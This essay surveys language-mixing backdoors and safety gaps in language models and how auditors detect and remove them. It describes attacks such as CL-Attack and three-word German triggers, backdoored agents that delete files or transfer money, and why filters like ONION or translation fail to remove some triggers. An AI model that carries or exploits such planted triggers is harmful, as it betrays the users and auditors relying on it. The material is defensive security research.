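A model that rarely refuses harmful requests in mixed or romanised text isn't necessarily giving harmful help. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On average they refused 93.2% of harmful requests in Arabic script but only 25.4% of the same requests in Latin letters. When romanising a request stopped a model from refusing it, the model usually gave a confused reply instead, and 64.2% of all answers to the romanised requests were off topic. Specific harmful content was rare in every script. A test that counts every non-refusal as unsafe would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual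 Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly warns that in languages that models write poorly, ungrammatical answers are easily confused with unsafe ones.

Models aren't always less safe outside English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested 61 combinations of models and settings on MultiJail, and 22 of them failed most often in English. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Misunderstanding explained little of this difference, because only 2.2% of the Grok responses showed signs of it. An auditor therefore needs to measure the gap for each model rather than assume its size or direction.

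### How a gap helps a backdoor hide

A safety gap is an unintended failure that arises because training covered some kinds of text badly, whereas a backdoor is planted deliberately. A gap is therefore not evidence of an attack, but it can help an attacker.

Few people read the relevant data. The training set for Kabir and colleagues' filter contains 21,516 prompts. Two-thirds of them are romanised or mixed, and software produced these without manual checks. There is no reason to suspect poisoning here, but a few hundred altered examples, like the Thai ones in the earlier case, could easily escape notice in a similar dataset.

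The other is that odd behaviour on mixed text already has an innocent explanation. Take the narrow trigger from the earlier example of false activations, which matched 40 of 20,000 mixed prompts, or about two in 1,000. Suppose that an auditor tests 1,000 mixed prompts and reads 20 randomly chosen failures. If the model has 30 ordinary failures plus the two that the backdoor caused, the chance of reading at least one of those two is

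$$1 - \frac{12}{32} \times \frac{11}{31} \approx 0.87$$

If the model is bad at mixed text and has 120 ordinary failures, the chance drops to

$$1 - \frac{102}{122} \times \frac{101}{121} \approx 0.30$$

Even then, the auditor may dismiss what looks like one more mistake by a model that is known to make many.

### What 12% against 3% could mean

Now suppose that the trigger is more common, and that an auditor writes 1,000 harmless requests in English while a bilingual colleague writes a natural Hindi–English version of each. The model fails on 3% of the English prompts and 12% of the mixed ones. With this many prompts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But either a general weakness or a planted trigger could produce the 120 failures on mixed prompts.

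| Mixed prompts | Number | Failures from a general weakness | Failures with a planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three words in Hindi | 95 | 11 (12%) | 93 (98%) |
| All others | 905 | 109 (12%) | 27 (3%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 120 (12%) |

The overall failure rate is the same, but with the trigger, 78% of the failures come from fewer than 10% of the prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can sort the failures by features such as the position, length and direction of the switch. If the auditor tries enough features, one will look suspicious by chance, so the auditor needs to confirm any pattern on new prompts.

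The best confirmation is a near-miss test. In the 95 prompts that begin in Hindi, the auditor could move the Hindi to the end, using about the same number of words and keeping the sentences natural. A general weakness should still cause roughly 11 failures, while a trigger that depends on position should cause about three. The auditor could also paraphrase the Hindi without moving it. If the failures then disappear, the trigger may be a particular word.

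The auditor should also run all 1,000 requests entirely in Hindi. If about 12% fail then too, the problem is probably Hindi rather than mixing, as in the hallucination tests on Llama 3.1. This result doesn't rule out a backdoor, because one triggered by the whole language, like those in *BadLingual*, would also raise the failure rate in Hindi.

The pattern of failures can also help distinguish a backdoor from poor comprehension. A model that doesn't understand the text should fail in many ways, with off-topic replies, partial answers and mistakes in both directions. If 90 of 120 failures are the same refusal, or if a classifier mislabels negative reviews as positive but hardly ever the reverse, a planted behaviour becomes much more likely. If the model can correctly translate the prompts it failed on, that is only weak evidence of an attack, because Bin Safi found that ordinary models could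 often identify the meaning of a romanised request that they had failed to act on.

A comparison with an unpoisoned model of the same kind can also separate the two explanations. If that model fails on 3% of the English prompts and 11% of the mixed ones, the unexplained part of the gap is

$$(12 - 3) - (11 - 3) = 1$$

percentage point, which could easily be chance. If it fails on only 4% of the mixed prompts, eight points remain unexplained. Different training data could still account for them, so the auditor would need the other tests as well.

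Zhang, Patel and colleagues use a statistical model that extends this comparison to many models and languages at once. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the general safety of model $j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is its particular strength or weakness in language $L$. The difficulty depends on the prompt ($\beta_i$), the language ($\gamma_L$), and anything unusual about that prompt in that language ($\tau_{iL}$). $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability.

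The formula was not designed to find backdoors, but it helps show which ones would stand out. A trigger such as "the first three words are in Hindi" would make one model fail on prompts that similar models handle well, and no term in the formula accounts for that. A backdoor triggered by all Hindi text would simply lower $\delta_{jL}$ for Hindi, which would look like an ordinary weakness in that language. The same would happen with a backdoor that made a model slightly worse on every mixed prompt, if the auditor treated mixed text as one more language. Changing where the prompt switches languages would not expose that backdoor either, so the auditor would have to compare the model with an unpoisoned one and examine the kind of mistakes the suspect model makes.

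## Finding and removing language-based triggers

The possible defences depend on what the defender can access. A company that runs a chatbot can change users' text before the model receives it. Anyone with the model's weights can inspect or retrain the model, and anyone with the training data can search it for poisoned examples. An outside auditor may only be able to send prompts and read the answers.

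Published tests of defences against language-mixing triggers mostly cover three methods. ONION, the perplexity filter that Kim and Lee tested, deletes surprising words. TranslateDefense, which Zheng and colleagues designed against their own attack, translates mixed text into one language. Clean fine-tuning trains the backdoored model further on unpoisoned examples. The table gives attack success rates after each defence. Without any defence, every rate was at least 96.6%.

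| Trigger and task | Model | ONION | Clean fine-tuning | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-Attack, film reviews | Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 35.5% |
| CL-Attack, product reviews | Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 86.0% | 34.5% |
| CL-Attack, question answering | Llama 3 8B | 97.5% | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| First three words in German, film reviews | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 95.4% | 43.4% | not tested |
| First three words in German, film reviews | Gemma 3 4B | 92.2% | 33.2% | not tested |
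| First three words in German, film reviews | Llama 3 8B | 83.4% | 34.0% | not tested |
| First three words in German, question answering | Gemma 3 4B | 52.0% | 9.4% | 13.6–14.8% |
| First three words in German, question answering | Llama 3 8B | 55.4% | 6.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

The German-word results come from Lackner, who translated the data into English in one test and into German in another, which is why there are two translation figures. The two studies ran the defences differently, which explains some of the largest gaps in the table.

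### Deleting surprising words

ONION removes each word in turn and measures how the perplexity of the text changes. For a word $w_i$ in a text $x$, the change is

$$\Delta_i = \text{PPL}(x \text{ without } w_i) - \text{PPL}(x)$$

If removing a word lowers the perplexity by more than a set amount, ONION deletes it. Lackner set this amount at 50.

ONION works well against a lone rare word such as "cf", but less well when several words are out of place, because it tests the removal of one word at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "aber eine Sache's for sure" has a perplexity of 300. Removing "aber" lowers it to 285, removing "Sache" lowers it to 265, and removing "eine" raises it to 310. None of these drops is large enough for ONION to delete a word, even if removing all three German words would lower the perplexity to 80.

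This may be why ONION did so little on the film reviews. Lackner measured perplexity with XGLM 1.7B, a multilingual model. Switching to GPT-2 made little difference, and the attack still succeeded between 86.4% and 96.2% of the time. ONION should do better against a single German word, but Lackner tested defences only against the three-word trigger.

On question answering, ONION cut the attack success rate to just over half, but it also halved the models' clean scores. Language models often assign low probability to names and numbers, which many of the questions ask for. If ONION deletes them from the passage, the model can't give the right answer. Removing a word from a short film review usually doesn't change its verdict, and accuracy on clean reviews changed by less than seven percentage points on every model.

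Zheng and colleagues applied ONION to whole sentences. For CL-Attack, they deleted only the sentence that raised perplexity most, and they deleted nothing if the text had fewer than two sentences. Many film reviews in this dataset are a single sentence or less, so the filter may often have left them unchanged. In a longer text, deleting one German sentence can leave another in place, and the order of the languages stays the same.

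They also filtered both the training data and the test inputs, so the backdoor could survive the filtering. Suppose ONION always deletes the Chinese part of a Chinese–English–German text. The poisoned training examples would then be in English followed by German, the model could learn that order as the trigger, and the filtered test inputs would match it. This is plausible because Zheng and colleagues found that two-language triggers worked almost every time. In the same tests, ONION raised the success rate of the biblical-style trigger on film reviews from 84.5% to 93.5%.

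Their results therefore don't show that CL-Attack would still work if a developer added a filter after training. A backdoor trained on all three languages should fail if the filter completely removed one of them.

Lackner tried both versions on the film reviews. Filtering the training data as well as the inputs lowered the success rates further, to between 81.6% and 85.4%. But it also reduced Qwen's accuracy on clean reviews to 52.8%, mostly because the model gave invalid labels, such as "good" where the test expected "positive".

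### Putting everything into one language

CL-Attack still worked about a third of the time after TranslateDefense translated the text into a single language, which should remove the order of languages that acts as the trigger. Zheng and colleagues explain that machine-translated text differs in wording from the original, and that a model can learn this difference as a trigger.

Their set-up makes this likely. They translated only mixed texts, and each clean example was in one language, so the defence changed only the poisoned examples, which kept the attacker's label. The model could learn to give the attacker's output for text in the style of this translation program.

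The defence could create a new problem for bilingual users. If someone writes a harmless message in Spanish and English, the defence translates it, and the result may resemble the poisoned training text. The backdoor could then fire even though the untranslated message would not have activated it. Zheng and colleagues did not test natural mixed text, so the size of this risk is unknown.

Lackner avoided the problem by translating the whole dataset, including texts that were already in one language, so translated wording no longer distinguished the poisoned examples. The remaining success rates were somewhat lower, but the clean scores fell sharply. The next table compares the clean scores on question answering with Llama 3 8B, where 1 means a perfect word-for-word match with the correct answers.

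| Defence | Clean score, CL-Attack | Clean score, three German words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 0.647 |
| ONION | 0.657 | 0.355 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.829 |
| Translation | 0.656 | 0.399 (English), 0.402 (German) |

TranslateDefense appears to do no harm in the CL-Attack column because it did not translate the clean test texts. Lackner's figures, which are for translated texts, show a loss in performance. Part of that loss may come from the scoring, since a correct answer can lose points if the translator changes the spelling of a name.

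Neither study translated only the inputs to an already poisoned model, though someone who downloads a suspect model could do this. It might work better than the published results suggest, because the model could not have learned the translator's wording as a substitute trigger.

TranslateDefense ignores text in a single language, so it would miss a whole-language trigger like the one in *BadLingual*. If the trigger were German, a German prompt would reach the model unchanged and activate the backdoor. To prevent this, the developer would have to translate every German prompt. Unicode normalisation wouldn't help with any of these triggers, because they use ordinary characters.

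### Training the backdoor away

Lackner tested clean fine-tuning by training each backdoored model on 4,000 new, unpoisoned examples. The attack still worked on 33% to 43% of the film reviews but on less than 10% of the questions. Lackner describes the question dataset as the more complex and robust setting.

A more specific explanation is the mix of languages in the clean data. The reviews are all in English, so nothing in them contradicts the rule that German at the start means "positive", whereas half of the question dataset is German. If the new examples had the same balance, the models saw about 2,000 German examples with correct answers, which should weaken any link between German and the attacker's answer, "42". These models' clean scores also rose from about 0.65 to more than 0.82, so the extra training changed the models considerably.

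The same explanation fits CL-Attack, which survived clean fine-tuning at rates of 86% to 100%. The clean texts for this attack were all in one language, so the models were never trained on mixed text with correct answers. Neither study tried fine-tuning a backdoored model on bilingual writing with correct labels, which is the obvious next test.

Results vary widely for other pattern triggers. Kim and Lee used only 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. On Llama 2 7B, this lowered the success rate of a syntactic trigger for abusive output only from 96.3% to 94.5%. The rate for another pattern trigger, text that GPT-4o had rewritten in its own style, fell from 83.5% to 1.8%, so a trigger with no fixed wording isn't necessarily hard to remove.

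Kim and Lee propose a different approach, defensive poisoning. The developer plants four known triggers, each paired with a string of random words, and then trains the model to answer normally when they appear. If the model handles the attacker's trigger in a similar way, removing the known backdoors should also remove the unknown one. On Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, this lowered the attack success rate to 3.7% or less for every trigger tested.

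The number of planted triggers matters, though. With six triggers instead of four, attacks on a smaller Qwen3 model succeeded 38.5% to 97.2% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest the model had learned to respond to anything unusual. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could not directly detect this failure.

None of Kim and Lee's triggers mixed languages. In a related study, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3 8B agents that could delete files or transfer money. Some of the triggers were whole languages, including French, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Across 115 experiments, planting a second, known backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors.

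Training away the known backdoor removed most of the rest. When the agents learned to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they learned to announce the known trigger and refuse the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

The outcome also depended on how well the two triggers matched. When both were languages, the original backdoor always either disappeared in the first step or began to cause the defender's planted action. A defender who suspects a French trigger might therefore benefit from planting a Japanese one. It is unclear whether this would work against a trigger based on the order of languages.

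Normal behaviour after such training doesn't prove that the trigger is gone. In an example where the trigger was a range of internet addresses, Huang and colleagues still found traces of it in the model's middle layers. They did not show whether later training could bring the attack back.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A linear probe can detect a backdoor only if its training examples reveal the right signal. The French and English sentences used for Gaperon did not. Antoun and colleagues found features that did detect Gaperon's trigger, but they needed prompts containing the trigger to find them.

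Probes can sometimes detect a backdoor without being trained on examples of its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Probes trained only on generic contrasts recognised when these models were about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. But this works only when the model is processing a triggered input, so a probe is more useful for monitoring a finished product than for finding the trigger.

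*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks for pattern triggers without using any triggered inputs. It relies on the idea that a backdoor makes the attacker's label easy to reach, so a small change to the weights can make the model output that label even when the trigger is absent.

For a film-review classifier, CLIBE would take up to 80 negative reviews and search for a small change to one attention layer that makes the model label them positive. It would then test the altered model on other negative reviews. If the model has a backdoor, the change should push nearly all of these towards "positive" by a similar amount. Otherwise, it should affect them unevenly, because it was tailored to the first set.

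To measure this, CLIBE calculates how far the score of the target label $t$ exceeds the highest score of any other label:

$$d(x) = z_t(x) - \max_{y \neq t} z_y(x)$$

Here $z_y(x)$ is the model's score for label $y$. CLIBE sorts the values of $d$ into narrow bins and calculates their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of reviews in bin $k$. If the reviews are evenly divided among four bins, the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. With 16 bins, it is $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. CLIBE flags a model if the entropy is below 2.0. In one comparison of toxicity classifiers, a model with a style backdoor scored 1.11 and a clean one scored 2.89.

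The table compares CLIBE with PICCOLO, an earlier tool that tries to reconstruct trigger words. Each range gives the share of backdoored models that the tool detected on four datasets.

| Trigger | CLIBE, BERT | CLIBE, RoBERTa | PICCOLO, BERT | PICCOLO, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 90–100% | 90–100% | 20–92.5% | 0–50% |
| Writing style | 95–100% | 85–100% | 7.5–45% | 0–15% |
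| Sentence structure | 75–100% | 80–100% | 10–67.5% | 0–52.5% |

PICCOLO tries to reconstruct a trigger's words, so it does badly on triggers that have no particular words. Triggers based on language patterns should have none either, so CLIBE is the more promising approach. However, Zeng and colleagues did not test CLIBE on language mixing, and their main tests used small classifiers, not chat models.

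CLIBE wrongly flagged up to 10% of the clean models. When backdoors are rare, such false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose ten of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner flags 90% of those and 5% of the clean ones. It would flag nine backdoored models and about 50 clean ones. Zeng and colleagues scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found one that probably had a backdoor.

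Zeng and colleagues also extended CLIBE to text generators by using a toxicity detector to guide the search, which could suit a backdoor that produces abusive text. In a presentation of the work, they acknowledge that CLIBE is hard to extend to backdoors that always produce the same sequence of words, such as Lackner's "42".

For fixed outputs, Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner may be more useful. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner gets a model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. If a model with CL-Attack's backdoor leaked several of these texts, a human reader might easily see that they share the same order of languages, even if the scanner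 could not reconstruct it.

Memorisation isn't guaranteed, however. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it when they tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own. Their alternative starts with a public model that the defender trusts. They train this model on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations. They then give both models new prompts and look for those on which the activations differ most:

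$$s(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \rVert$$

Here $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect model's activation at layer $l$, and $h_l^{r}(x)$ is that of the trained copy. If the everyday prompts never contain the trigger, the copy cannot learn how the suspect model responds to it, so the two models' activations should differ on triggered prompts.

Prompts close to the trigger can also stand out, which helps a defender who doesn't know what to look for. For eight planted backdoors, triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones on a related measure of the difference. Prompts close to the trigger scored between 0.5 and 33 standard deviations above, so some were almost indistinguishable from ordinary prompts.

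Language triggers would make it hard to choose the everyday prompts. If German activates the backdoor and the prompts include plenty of German, the copy also learns the hidden behaviour and no longer differs from the suspect model. If all the prompts are in English, the copy may differ from the suspect model on any German text, with or without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test a language-mixing trigger, so it is unclear how serious this problem is.

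### Searching with prompts alone

An auditor who can only send prompts has to try possible triggers. For an attack like CL-Attack on a model that supports 50 languages, the first segment can be in any of them, and each later segment can be in any language except the one just before it. The number of three-part orders is

$$50 \times 49 \times 49 = 120{,}050$$

A trigger can be a sequence of languages that returns to the first one. Zheng and colleagues tested one such sequence, Spanish–English–Spanish, and it succeeded at least 98% of the time on every task.

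An auditor can't find CL-Attack's trigger by refining a rough guess, because near matches never activated the backdoor. For some word triggers, however, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate the backdoor, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

An auditor can still feasibly test a classifier on every three-part order. Suppose the auditor translates one negative review into each order, and the classifier gets 5% of them wrong through ordinary mistakes. About 6,000 orders would look suspicious. Retesting those orders with a second review would leave about 300, and a third review would leave about 15. A real trigger with a success rate near 100% should remain after every round.

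The whole search would take about 126,000 prompts, or twice that if the auditor doesn't know the attacker's label and so uses positive reviews too. At ten prompts a second, the larger search would take seven hours. A model that reads Tamil badly may fail repeatedly on orders that include Tamil, but it would do so on many of them, whereas the backdoor should affect only one.

Adding a fourth segment multiplies the number of orders by 49, to nearly 5.9 million. At the same speed, the search would take about two weeks. Even the shorter search could be impractical on a service that charges for each prompt or limits how many can be sent. An auditor who knows which languages appear in the model's fine-tuning data could shorten the search by testing only those.

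Lackner's triggers are harder to list. An auditor could insert one to five words from 49 languages into an English sentence at ten positions, which gives

$$49 \times 10 \times 5 = 2{,}450$$

combinations. That is a short list, but it doesn't include "the first adjective" or "the first noun phrase", both of which Lackner used. The auditor also has to know what a successful attack looks like. A flipped label is easy to count, while a slightly worse answer to an open question may not be noticeable in a single test.

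### Auditing the training data

Poisoned examples are easiest to find in the training data, because the attacker's output appears beside the trigger. The auditor uses software to label the language of every word or segment, then describes each example by its language pattern, such as "Chinese, English, German" or "three German words, then English". Finally, the auditor compares the outputs within each pattern with those in the rest of the data.

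Suppose that 200 of 4,000 film reviews begin in German and all of them are labelled positive. If half of the reviews in the dataset are positive, the probability of this happening by chance is

$$0.5^{200} \approx 6 \times 10^{-61}$$

Even 20 such reviews would be suspicious, since the chance that all 20 are positive is about one in a million. The auditor could therefore compare hundreds of patterns with few false alarms.

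Harmless mixed-language text makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose the dataset also contains 400 ordinary mixed reviews, half of them positive. Then 400 of the 600 mixed reviews (67%) are positive, which might only mean that bilingual reviewers liked the films. If 20 of the ordinary reviews also begin with three German words, and half of those are positive, then 210 of the 220 reviews with that pattern (95%) are positive. The poisoning is much easier to see in the exact pattern than in the total, so the auditor has to include the pattern in the comparison.

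The language labels will contain errors, particularly for words that exist in both languages, such as "Film". These errors should hide few poisoned examples if the trigger is three words long, but could hide many more if it is a single word.

The outputs may be easier to find than the triggers. In Lackner's question-answering data, 200 unrelated questions all have the answer "42", which an auditor could find by counting repeated answers. Finding insults and refusals would require software that groups similar texts. If the planted behaviour is a slightly less helpful answer, the auditor may have to read examples from each pattern and judge their quality.

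This kind of audit is practical for fine-tuning data but much harder for pre-training text collected from the web. That text has no labels, so the auditor can only examine what follows each language switch. It also contains a huge number of harmless switches, since web pages mix languages in menus, quotations and product names.

For example, suppose 1% of a billion documents mix languages, and software also mislabels 0.5% of the others as mixed. The auditor then has about 15 million documents to consider. An attacker's 25,600 poisoned documents, the number used for each trigger in Gaperon, would make up only 0.17% of these.

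A rare pattern would still stand out. If Chinese–English–German documents normally occur once in a million, the collection contains 1,000 clean ones, and the poisoned documents make up 96% of the group. By contrast, three foreign words at the start of an English page could be a title or a greeting. CL-Attack's trigger may therefore be easier to find at web scale than Lackner's, provided the software labels the language of each segment, not just the whole document.

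### What these defences cost bilingual users

The simplest response to a suspicious dataset is to delete every mixed-language example. In the dataset with 400 ordinary mixed reviews and 200 poisoned ones, two-thirds of the deleted reviews would be harmless. The model would then train on less of the mixed-language text that many people write, and on fewer correctly labeled examples that could counteract a language trigger from another source. If a bilingual reader corrects the 200 labels instead, the developer can keep all the text.

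Filtering users' prompts affects every conversation. If ONION deletes "kürzer" from the German–English request "Kannst du this paragraph kürzer machen?" ("Can you make this paragraph shorter?"), the instruction to shorten the paragraph is lost. A monolingual user would rarely lose a word this way, because the filter seldom scores ordinary words as so unlikely when the whole prompt is in one language.

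Translation can also remove what the user is asking about. If a language learner asks "What does 'Ich kann heute nicht kommen' mean?", translation turns the question into "What does 'I cannot come today' mean?", and the model can only repeat the answer. Translating into English also removes the difference between the formal and informal German words for "you", and the model may reply in a language that the user did not choose. Lackner raises a similar objection to translating multilingual training data into one language, which reduces its linguistic diversity.

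These drawbacks affect many people for each attack that the defence blocks. In the earlier example of a million prompts, 20,000 contained more than one language and only 40 matched the narrow trigger by accident. Translating all the mixed-language prompts would alter 500 of them for every accidental activation it could prevent.

A developer could limit the harm by testing with translation. The model would answer a sample of mixed prompts twice, in the original and in translation, and users would see only the answer to the original. If the answers differ much more often for one pattern of switching than for others, the developer can investigate that pattern. This wouldn't stop the first attacks, and translation errors would cause some of the differences, but users could keep writing normally while the developer looks for the trigger.
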